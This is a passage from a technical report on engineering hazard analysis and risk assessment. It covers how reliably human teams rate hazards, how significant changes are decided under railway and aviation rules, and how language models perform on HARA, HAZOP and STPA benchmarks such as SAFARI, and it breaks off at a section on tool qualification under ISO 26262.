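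The assessment body has no veto. The proposer decides whether and how to take account of its conclusions, and has to justify any disagreement in writing. But if another project uses the same system under the same conditions and with equivalent acceptance criteria, its assessment body may not question the earlier assessment report. National authorities may request extra checks only if they can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This saves suppliers from repeating assessments in every country, but it can also carry one assessor's mistake into other countries.

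### Regulators and self-assessment

In aviation, the certifying authority checks the analysis from outside the company. Manufacturers normally seek its agreement at an early stage on how they will show compliance, because a dispute over a severity class is much cheaper to settle before the design exists. Within the company, ARP4754B recommends that someone independent validate the requirements for functions at levels A and B.

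In aviation, if analysts wrongly rate a failure condition as major, the function may start at level C, where the recommendation for independence no longer applies. The authority then has to notice the mistake. ISO 26262 avoids this weakness for the HARA. In the United States, the FAA may delegate some of its checks to authorised employees of the manufacturer. Since the 2020 law on aircraft certification, it must review the assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on an airliner's critical design features.

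Under UL 4600, the independent assessor leaves the technical review to the developer's self-assessment. People close to the project therefore make the hardest technical judgements, unless the developer does more than the standard requires.

Independent review protects mainly against pressure and self-interest. The reviewer can still be wrong for the same reasons as the author, particularly if both trained in the same company or trust the same software.

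### Deciding whether a change is significant

Under Regulation 402/2013, the proposer also decides whether an independent assessment is compulsory. If a change affects safety and no national rule determines whether it is significant, the proposer decides this "by expert judgement", using the six criteria described earlier. The regulation does not weight the criteria or set a score above which a change counts as significant.

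Suppose a railway wants to replace platform dispatchers with cameras that show the driver the doors. A failure could kill a passenger. The technology is common elsewhere but new to this railway, the equipment is simple, and the railway could monitor the change and bring the dispatchers back. Last year it shortened its station stops, a change it judged not significant.

Two experts could cite the criteria correctly and still disagree about whether the cameras are significant. One might point to the possible death and the shorter stops, while the other might say that the system is simple, proven and easy to reverse. Webinar answers published by Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) describe the criteria as an aid to systematic thinking that can't replace the analyst's expert judgement. The answers also stress that the railway must still assess and control the risk after a "not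 significant" decision. It can do so with its ordinary methods and without an outside assessor.

ERA estimates that companies consider less than 5% of changes significant. Most changes to a railway are small, so the figure doesn't prove that companies avoid assessment. But the proposer has an interest in deciding that a change is not significant, because a significant change brings more work and an independent assessor who may find problems. The safeguards are the written justification, supervision by the national safety authority and annual reports in which railways must summarise these decisions. All of them may take effect only after the change is in service. Having an independent person check a sample of the "not significant" decisions before then would be an improvement at low cost.

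### Fixed rules or open criteria

Engineers disagree about how much a standard should prescribe. Fixed rules make results easier to compare, and a company can apply them without many specialists. This matters because, according to ERA, a large majority of companies had difficulty understanding and applying the EU's common safety method. Many were more used to following rules than to managing risk.

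Organisations often write their own rules where the standards leave room for judgement. Crossrail gave its contractors a common risk matrix. Metrolinx, the public transport agency for the Toronto region, adapts EN 50126-1 in its *RAMS Risk Assessment Process* to give staff and contractors a common understanding of risk assessment and a systematic process for it.

The main objection to fixed rules is that they reflect only the technology and accidents known when they were written. The controllability classes in ISO 26262 worked well while every car had a driver, but analysts of driverless vehicles had to work out for themselves how to apply them. Rules can also make results look more comparable than they are. The two teams that rated unintended braking as ASIL C and ASIL D both applied the same table correctly, and studies have found that real analysts disagree too.

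Open criteria such as UL 4600's leave room for new technology and require developers to explain why their product is safe, but they also depend heavily on the quality of the assessor. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and that the independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

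How detailed the rules should be depends on how well engineers understand the technology. For conventional train brakes, decades of experience justify detailed rules, and a project that departs from them should have to explain why. Nobody has comparable experience with driverless taxis, so a fixed list of hazards would soon be out of date. A standard can still set strict rules for the analyst's judgement. It can require a reason for each rating, a higher class in case of doubt and a reviewer from outside the project, whichever hazards the team finds. ISO 26262 requires much of this for the HARA. UL 4600 would be stronger if the independent assessor also had to judge the technical argument.

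| Standard | Mainly fixed by rule | Mainly left to people | In case of doubt | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rating classes, ASIL table, rationale for each class | Boundary, hazards, situations, choice of class | A note advises the higher class | Reviewer at grade I3 for every HARA |
| ISO 21448 | Steps of the analysis, need for acceptance criteria and validation targets | Triggering conditions, level of acceptable risk | Cautious data in the false braking example | Review before release, no scale of independence |
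| UL 4600 | Safety case, hazard log, prompts, performance indicators | Analysis method, rating scale, meaning of "safe" | Developer argues that the doubt is acceptable | Self-assessment of content; independent assessor for completeness and conformity |
| EN 50126 with Regulation 402/2013 | Division of work, acceptance principles, SIL bands | Estimates, choice of principle, significance of a change | Estimates must be robust to small changes | Independent safety assessor where required; assessment body for significant changes |
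| ARP4761A with FAA rules | Severity classes, probability targets, ban on catastrophic single failures | List of functions, effects, pilots' response | Worst effect decides the class | Certifying authority, partly through delegates; independent validation at levels A and B |

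## How reliable are hazard analyses made by people?

A hazard analysis is reliable if a second team analysing the same system would reach the same result, and valid if that result is correct. Reliability is easier to test because researchers only need to compare the results of two teams. Few have done so, and experiments with railway or aircraft analysts are hard to find. The most useful evidence comes from a workshop on automotive HARAs and a European project on a chemical plant.

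### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, divided 12 people with experience of automotive functional safety into three groups of four. Eight were specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. Each group rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't.

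The groups had 25 minutes to agree on severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. They rated the same two events four times, and some members changed tables after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules that based severity on the speeds involved and what the pod hits, and controllability on speed, distance, braking strength and the time left before a collision.

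| Round | Rules | ASILs for driving into a person | ASILs for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two grades apart | A, A, A |

In round 1, no two groups gave the same ASIL to either event. In round 2, one group decided that driving into a person needed no ISO 26262 safety requirements, while the other two rated it ASIL C.

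The rules helped less than the researchers had hoped. In the last round, all three groups chose ASIL A for unintended braking, but two rated its severity S1 and the third S2. Since the ASIL depends on the sum of the classes, a difference in exposure or controllability ratings must have offset the difference in severity. Controllability ratings varied more once the groups had rules. The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but those ratings also varied widely.

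The study is small, and no group went through all four rounds without rules, so the final agreement may partly result from repetition or from people carrying ratings from one table to the next. The study is good evidence that experienced people can differ by two or three grades, but weak evidence about how much rules help.

Rules can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. One entry in the controllability table rates a slow pod as harder to control when a collision is more than two seconds away than when it is one to two seconds away. Khastgir and colleagues told the participants not to question the rules, so a group that followed this one would have agreed on a rating that was probably wrong.

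### Seven teams and an ammonia store

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a larger exercise in which seven teams from several European countries analysed the same ammonia store, each with its own methods. The teams received the same documents and visited the site once. Six then estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would need.

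The six teams' estimates differed enormously, so the organisers had them repeat the exercise with some assumptions fixed in advance. These are three of the results:

| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Estimates with shared assumptions, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
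| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

The teams disagreed about the pipe mostly because they had made different assumptions. One team had analysed 10 metres of it and others up to 900 metres, and one team assumed that it was in use for only 20 hours a year. Once everyone assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, most of the disagreement disappeared.

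For the unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes but found failure data for only one. It had to guess the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. For the truck's tank, the spread of estimates grew because one team's second estimate was about 600 times its first. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that shared assumptions reduced most differences to a factor of 10 to 100, which slightly overstates the agreement in their figures.

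The six teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank least likely, and four ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm most likely. The team that counted failures got nearly the opposite order, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reviewed benchmark exercises in which different teams estimated the risk of the same accident. The teams' estimates often differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the worst case by a factor of a million. When two estimates are that far apart, at least one is badly wrong. Rae and colleagues think such analyses probably help people design safer systems, but reject the claim that the final number is accurate enough to compare with a target. This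 is a problem for the railway procedure, in which a tenfold difference changes the safety integrity level (SIL) by one.

### Why analysts disagree

Some disagreement comes from different assumptions about the system. The teams with 10 and 900 metres of pipe were assessing different systems. In the pod workshop, the shortened rules didn't specify whether a collision was frontal or from the side, so the groups made their own assumptions. A fuller system description prevents much of this disagreement, and a written reason for each rating, which ISO 26262 requires, helps a reviewer find the rest.

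Analysts can also agree on the facts but apply the rating scale differently. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises ISO 26262 because a team can rate exposure either by how long a situation lasts or by how often it occurs. Reversing out of a parking space happens on almost every drive, so it is rated E4 by frequency. If it takes 10 seconds of a half-hour drive, it takes up about 0.6% of the operating time, so it is rated E2 by duration. For an event rated S3 and C3, E4 gives ASIL D and E2 gives ASIL B.

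Either reading can be right, depending on the fault. A fault that strikes at a random moment will seldom coincide with those 10 seconds, but one that lies dormant until the driver selects reverse can take effect on every drive. The ammonia teams had a similar problem with the word "catastrophic". Some assumed that a catastrophic rupture of the refrigerated tank would release everything into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. Definitions and practice on shared examples, often called calibration, can remove most disagreements of this kind.

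Calibration can't remove real uncertainty. If a ship's ammonia tank ruptures, some of the ammonia dissolves in the water and some evaporates. The teams' estimates ranged from 8% to 60% for the share that evaporates, and from 185 to 3,100 metres for the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people. Requiring every team to assume 30% evaporation would bring the distances closer together, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how ammonia behaves on water. That would take experiments, and until someone does them, teams can only honestly give a range.

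### Comparing lists of hazards

All of this concerns hazards that the analysts had already identified. Finding out how many they missed is harder, because that would require a complete list of hazards, which is what the analysis is meant to produce. Waiting for accidents doesn't help much either. Rae and colleagues point out that if an analysis predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that the analysis was correct. Researchers therefore compare an analysis with a substitute for the complete list, such as the results of another method, a list by experts or the record of later accidents.

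Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. One researcher applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA and found 21. The paper reported that 13 hazards appeared in both analyses, 9 only in the STPA analysis and 8 only in the FMEA analysis.

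The researchers who did the analyses also decided which hazards matched, and no outsider checked whether every item was a real hazard. The overlap depends on how they counted, since the 13 matched FMEA items in their table correspond to only 11 STPA items. Many entries, such as a missing brake signal, would count as causes in a HARA, because they lead to the same few vehicle-level hazards. Each method also had only one analyst, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods.

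Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input, but it relies on a driver who may ignore the warning or override the brakes. Two hazard lists can agree because both leave out the same hazards.

Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analysis. They note, though, that STPA's developers had carried out or taken part in earlier comparisons of this kind. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, but it compares the analysis process and the resulting requirements, so it doesn't show which method misses fewer hazards.

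All the methods do less well in studies that use an expert list as the reference. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) tested STPA and two other methods that treat people and technology as one system. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate agreement with the reference and between repeated analyses by the same analyst. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with one of these methods, but that their pooled results were much better.

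### What accidents reveal

Accidents can expose hazards that an analysis missed or underrated, as the 737 MAX crashes did. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), written for the FAA, surveys aircraft accidents and incidents in which a fault or design error spread through connected systems. The systems the problem spread to typically behaved exactly as specified, which implies that a requirement was missing or incomplete.

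On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, a faulty unit sent angle-of-attack data with false spikes to the flight control system. The system didn't adequately check whether the values were plausible. It pitched the nose down abruptly, and 53 people went to hospital.

Such cases show what kind of hazard analysts tend to miss, but not how often they miss it. Wilkinson and colleagues selected accidents that fitted their question and did not compare each one with the original hazard analysis. A fair test would select old analyses whether or not an accident followed, and check each against the system's service record.

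People have to judge what caused an accident. Hulme and Stanton report in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* that 30 expert analysts using three methods agreed only weakly to moderately in their analyses of accidents that had already happened.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for hazards. Suppose two teams analyse a train independently. The first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 imply a total of 60:

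N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 hazards, so about 10 are still missing. Chance alone could make the estimated total of 60 too high or too low by roughly 10.

The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard because the first team found it. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are obscure, so this assumption usually fails. Suppose the train really has 80 hazards, half of them obvious:

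| | Obvious hazards | Obscure hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| First team finds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 18.75 | 1.25 | 20 |

The teams would still report 40, 30 and 20, and the formula would still give 60, but 30 hazards would be missing instead of 10. Shared training or a shared template also increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out any hazard that neither team could have imagined.

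The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one team looks mainly at parts and the other at interactions, so their findings overlap less, or when nobody notices that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Missing five such matches in the example would reduce the overlap to 15 and raise the estimate to 80. For the collision avoidance system, the published counts give 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards, of which the two analysts found 30. The analysts used different methods but worked from the same system description, so it isn't clear which bias is larger.

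For most projects, then, the result is best read as a minimum. It is still more informative than a single list, which gives no indication of what is missing. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second independent team impractical in the car industry because of its deadlines and costs, but Rae and colleagues think several independent analyses might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's safety. A company could compromise by having a second team repeat the work on one function in ten.

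### Using a human analysis as the reference

Researchers usually score a new method by comparing its output with an analysis by experts. Suppose they use the first team's 40 hazards as the reference and score the second team as if it were the new method. The second team gets 50% for completeness, and 10 of its 30 hazards count as false alarms, although they are real. If the train has 80 hazards, the second team found only 37.5% of them. Scoring this way overstates completeness because the reference consists mostly of obvious hazards, and any new hazard the method finds counts against it. Dallat and Salmon had experts re-examine their participants' false alarms, and the experts concluded that these may be credible risks.

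Ratings are also hard to score. If any group's ratings from the first round of the pod workshop were used as the reference, the other two groups of experts would score zero for their ASILs. A new method's score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often experts agree with each other on the same cases. They should count ratings that are too low separately from those that are too high, because underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it.

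A better reference would pool the lists of several independent teams and have experts judge every additional hazard without knowing who or what proposed it. The ratings need similar care. For *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models, engineers practised on the definitions and on borderline examples, then two of them reviewed each case and a senior engineer settled the remaining disagreements. This should remove careless errors and differences in how people use the scale. But where two competent engineers disagree because the evidence is thin, the senior engineer's decision replaces real uncertainty with a single right answer. If the published reference also kept the original ratings, a method could get credit for any rating that a competent engineer had defended.

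## How well does AI perform at hazard analysis?

A language model can draft a list of hazards for almost any product within minutes. Judging the list is harder because, as with human analyses, no complete list exists for comparison. Most studies have experts rate the output's correctness and usefulness, or measure how closely it matches an analysis by engineers. Few count the valid hazards that the model found and engineers missed, although that count would help a safety team most.

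*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 29 concern FMEA, 16 HARA, 10 fault trees and 10 STPA. The evidence is thinner than one would expect from 90 papers, because 26 of them only discuss ideas without fully implementing them. Many others test a model on a small or public example, and the model may have seen the published solution during training. It can then score well by recalling that solution instead of doing the analysis.

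### Proposing hazards

*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT workshop, describes an early failure. The user uploaded the STPA Handbook, the standard guide to the method, and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it proposed met the Handbook's definition of a hazard. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a cause rather than a hazard. An engineer who accepted such a list would start the analysis from broken parts, which defeats the purpose of STPA.

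Other early results were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in 2023 Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 proposed.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried several ways of sharing an STPA between ChatGPT and human experts, for an emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT alone may be too unreliable, but a carefully designed collaboration may outperform the experts.

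In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report much higher scores. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brake controls, along with losses, hazards and worked examples from the Handbook. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe action or a hazard could come about. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

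The 98% overstates how well the AI did. The prompt also included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. One of them reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Excluding them leaves 27 of the 50 scenarios marked correct and useful, or 54%.

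Similarity to an expert analysis can also be misleading. Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts (*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, 2026). All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. For example, the sentences "a closed valve raises the pressure" and "an open valve raises the pressure" are almost identical, but only one may be true for a given pipe.

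Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, between 7 and 13 would be valid, and an engineer would have to check all 34 to find out which. The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent, so checking accounts for nearly all the cost of such an analysis.

*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025) reports how 13 safety professionals rated analyses that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in November 2023 for consumer products including fire extinguishers, hammers and dehumidifiers. In 79% of the 24 assessments, the expert rated the completeness of the list of failure modes as good or better. But one expert pointed out that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that it needs regular outside inspection.

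Collier and colleagues then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each tool suggested some useful items that the others missed. Combining answers from several models should therefore give a longer list, although the researchers found merging them by hand very laborious. The models may also miss the same items if their developers trained them on similar text.

According to Siddique, a benchmark by Dokas (2026) found that performance also varies significantly between categories of safety-critical hazards, so a model with a good average can still be weak in one category. Siddique also describes a tool by Shentu and Trapp that suggests further causes while an engineer builds a fault tree. The tool widens the search, but it may adopt the engineer's way of dividing up the system and miss the same causes the engineer does.

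The most detailed test of how well AI performs a HARA is *SAFARI*, which contains 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial car projects. All the cases concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but they differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and nearby road users. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through 1,000 of the cases, with three similar solved cases as examples each time.

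In the first of two tasks, the models had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another language model compared their answers with the engineers' text and scored them from 0 to 1. The models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk when they answered directly, but none scored above 0.20 for the causal chain of the hazardous event. The paper's claim that models generally perform well at generating hazardous events is hard to reconcile with the causal-chain scores.

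The marking may partly explain the poor results. On a sample of 180 outputs, the marks correlated strongly with those of certified safety engineers, but this shows only that the marker and the engineers ranked the answers similarly. The marker could still have been too strict throughout. In one printed example, a model left out that the road ran downhill. The scenario summary printed with it doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may have lost marks for a detail it was never given.

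### Grading risk

Experts rated ChatGPT 3.5's scores lower than its lists. In the assessments that Collier and colleagues collected, experts rated the severity scores as poor or fair in 54% of cases, the likelihood scores in 70% and the detection scores in 65%. They objected that many scores looked too high or too low and that ChatGPT gave no reasons for them. The experts did not rate any human-written analyses for comparison, so it is unclear how a human FMEA would have scored.

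*SAFARI* compares the ratings with a reference. In its second task, the models rated exposure, severity and controllability and derived the ASIL. GPT-5.5 had the best result for the ASIL, with a macro-F1 of 0.261.

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of success. For ASIL B, precision (P) is the share of the events a model graded B that really are B. Recall (R) is the share of the real B events that the model graded B. The F1 score for that grade is:

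F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose 100 events include 70 rated QM, 15 rated A, 10 rated B and 5 rated C. A grader who marks every event QM is right 70% of the time, but the F1 score is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other grades, so the macro-F1 is 0.21. With this invented mix of grades, GPT-5.5's 0.261 would be only slightly better.

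The researchers also wrote a simple program as a baseline. It rates severity as S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases the rating on the difference in speed. It rates controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and as C0 otherwise. The table compares the program's macro-F1 with the best model's. The last column shows how many of the 18 combinations of model and prompt the program beat.

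| Rating | Program | Best model | Combinations beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

The program is a weak baseline. It gives a rating of C0, which means no ASIL is needed, to every hazard in which a driver is on board and the other road user is far enough away. Most of the models still did worse than the program on controllability.

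Each model took the test twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error much more common. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C events wrongly graded QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Accuracy alone can hide an increase in false QM grades. One of the Qwen models raised its ASIL accuracy from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best in the test, when it wrote out its reasoning. But QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often can get more answers right overall and still dismiss more of the events that need protection. Macro-F1 also falls short because it treats grading a C event as B the same as grading it QM. The rate of false QM grades matters more to a safety team than either score.

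### A pedestrian 33 metres ahead

In one example from *SAFARI*, a car approaches an urban intersection at 40 km/h and is slowing down. A pedestrian or cyclist is crossing the lane 33 metres ahead when the unwanted drive force sets in. The engineers and one of the models agreed on everything except controllability:

| | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
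| Engineers | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
| Model | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |

The researchers suspect that the model focused on the severity of the collision and overlooked the distance available for braking. A simple calculation partly supports this. At 40 km/h, the car travels 11.1 metres per second. If the fault accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared and the driver reacts after one second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops within about 25 metres. C3 is therefore hard to justify, because many drivers would avoid the collision.

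But a driver who needs 1.5 seconds would take about 35 metres to stop and would hit the person. C1, the class for harm that at least 99% of people could avoid, may be right if the driver already has a foot on the brake, or if the fault produces less acceleration than in this calculation. Otherwise a careful engineer could defend C2, which gives ASIL C. The benchmark would mark both C2 and C3 as wrong.

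The model's mistake here would make the car more expensive but not more dangerous, whereas underrating the same event by two classes would make the car cheaper but more dangerous.

### How far the benchmark reaches

All 3,000 cases in *SAFARI* involve the same malfunction, so they test how models respond to changes in the driving scenario but not how they would handle steering or brake malfunctions. The data also contain no ASIL D events, for which mistakes matter most.

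The ratings come from workshops in several industrial projects, and companies develop their own conventions, such as what distance counts as safe. A model given only three solved cases can't reliably infer these conventions. A new engineer would have the same problem, but could ask a colleague or read the company's guidelines. Retesting the models with such guidelines in the prompt would show how many errors come from missing conventions and how many from poor judgement.

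There is also no human score to compare with. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing ratings. Engineers who rate events from scratch can disagree much more, as the groups in the driverless pod workshop did. If another company's engineers took the same test, their macro-F1 might also be well below 1.

Developers have since released stronger models than the nine tested, so a model could probably score above 0.261 today. The results still give a reason to measure false QM grades separately for each new model and prompt, because a change that looked like an improvement made these grades far more frequent.

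### Deriving requirements

A HARA ends with safety goals. In *SAFARI*, the marking language model also scored how well each safety goal matched the engineers' version. The best score was 0.557 out of 1, which is surprisingly low given that every case involves the same malfunction and the goals should be similar.

Across models, safety-goal scores track ASIL accuracy almost exactly. One likely reason is that an event rated QM needs no safety goal, so a model that wrongly gives it an ASIL also writes a goal that the reference doesn't contain. The safety-goal score may therefore reflect the accuracy of the ratings more than how well models write requirements.

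The models also had to estimate how long the car can tolerate the fault before a hazardous event occurs. The smallest average error was about 314, presumably in milliseconds. In the motorway example, the safety requirement limited a false braking command to 0.3 seconds, so an error of this size could be as large as the limit itself. Written reasoning improved most of these estimates but made the risk ratings worse.

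Models also suggest protective measures that are weak or impractical. The safeguards in the study by Lee and colleagues were mostly procedures, such as instructions for staff, which depend on people following them every time. ChatGPT 3.5 suggested stronger measures for consumer products. Of the 114 measures that Collier and colleagues classified, 63 removed the hazard through design, 17 added a guard and 34 relied on warnings or training. But the experts also found impractical suggestions, such as eye protection built into a hammer.

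The first of these findings is based on a classification of the safeguards, and the second on a classification and expert opinion. Neither study checked whether the measures would have reduced the risk in a real design.

### Checking consistency

A hazard log can contain hundreds of links between hazards, causes, requirements and tests, and people easily overlook a missing one. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the hazard and loss in each of 75 pairs from the STPA Handbook were linked. Its answers matched the Handbook for 66 pairs. It found every link in the Handbook and added nine others.

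At least one of the additions looks right. In a radiation therapy example, the Handbook doesn't link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". GPT-4o added that link, and the researchers agreed with it. This is one of the few results in which a model found a valid item that experts had left out, although the item was a link, not a new hazard.

Finding every link is less impressive if the model also links pairs it shouldn't. For a military aircraft, the published scores imply that GPT-4o linked all 21 pairs, while the Handbook links only 19. A program that linked every pair would have scored the same. A reviewer can quickly reject a few unnecessary links, but in a log with thousands of possible pairs, rejecting them could take up much of the time saved.

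Models can also be inconsistent, failing to build on their own earlier answers. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found this in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models carried out two kinds of analysis, including an STPA, on their own. In an STPA, this can break the chain from a loss to a hazard to an unsafe control action, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

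*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a tool that validates its own hazard analysis. The paper also applies STPA to the tool. Such self-checks may catch broken links and entries in the wrong format, but they are less likely to catch a hazard the model left out, because the same model may miss it again during the check.

Engineers can do some checks with an ordinary program instead of a language model. For example, a program can add up the classes for severity, exposure and controllability and find every ASIL that doesn't match the sum. *SAFARI* checked its reference data this way.

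### What the standards need to know

For ISO 26262, the most relevant result is the rate of false QM grades. An event graded QM needs no safety goal, so engineers have no reason to return to it in later steps. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they also moved away from the standard's advice to choose the higher class when in doubt. The benchmark scored the models' answers but not the reasons the standard requires for them, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer could accept those reasons.

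The share of valid scenarios in a HAZOP matters under every standard that requires competent people to review the analysis, because it determines how much they have to check. Expert ratings of usefulness are a poor measure of completeness, because in most of these studies the experts judged what the model had written and not what was missing. Collier and colleagues did ask about missing failure modes, which revealed that the model had omitted the pressure vessel.

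None of these studies tested the judgements that the railway and aviation procedures depend on most. No model had to estimate how often a platform dispatcher stops a moving train, or classify the effects of a brake failure that pilots discover only after landing. A model's score on road scenarios can't show how well it would do either task.

### Engineers with and without AI

None of the studies described here measured whether engineers produce a better finished analysis with a language model than without one, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to use one. Most judged the model's draft before any engineer had corrected or relied on it.

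Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium assess the quality of hazard analyses drafted by models. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety* (Seldon, 2025) compares hazards, safety goals and requirements written by models with those of experienced engineers. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson et al., 2025), system experts assess a model's analysis of a portable water plant for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Such comparisons don't measure how a draft affects the engineers who use it, who might become less thorough even if the draft is good, or think of something new even if it is poor.

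Researchers in construction ran a randomised experiment in which engineering students looked for hazards with or without ChatGPT. The experiment tested only hazard recognition during a design session, which is one part of a hazard analysis, and students may use a model differently from experienced safety engineers.

Siddique calls for controlled studies with safety engineers and offers a mathematical model of how an AI draft could narrow their thinking. The model's values are assumed rather than measured, so it can't replace an experiment.

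In such an experiment, researchers would give teams with and without a language model the same system description and the same number of hours. Experts who don't know which teams had the model would judge all the hazards and count those that each team missed or underrated. The researchers would need many teams, because experienced teams' results vary so much even without a model.

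## Do existing rules for software tools cover an AI that drafts hazard analyses?

Safety standards have rules for software tools because a faulty compiler can put the same error into every car in a series, and a faulty test program can miss an error. A company that lets a language model draft a hazard analysis has to work out whether these rules apply.

Most of the rules follow the same logic. The company asks whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to reveal one and, if so, whether a later step would catch it. The less likely a later step is to catch the error, and the more harm the error could do, the more evidence the company needs that the tool works. Providing this evidence is called tool qualification.

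### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

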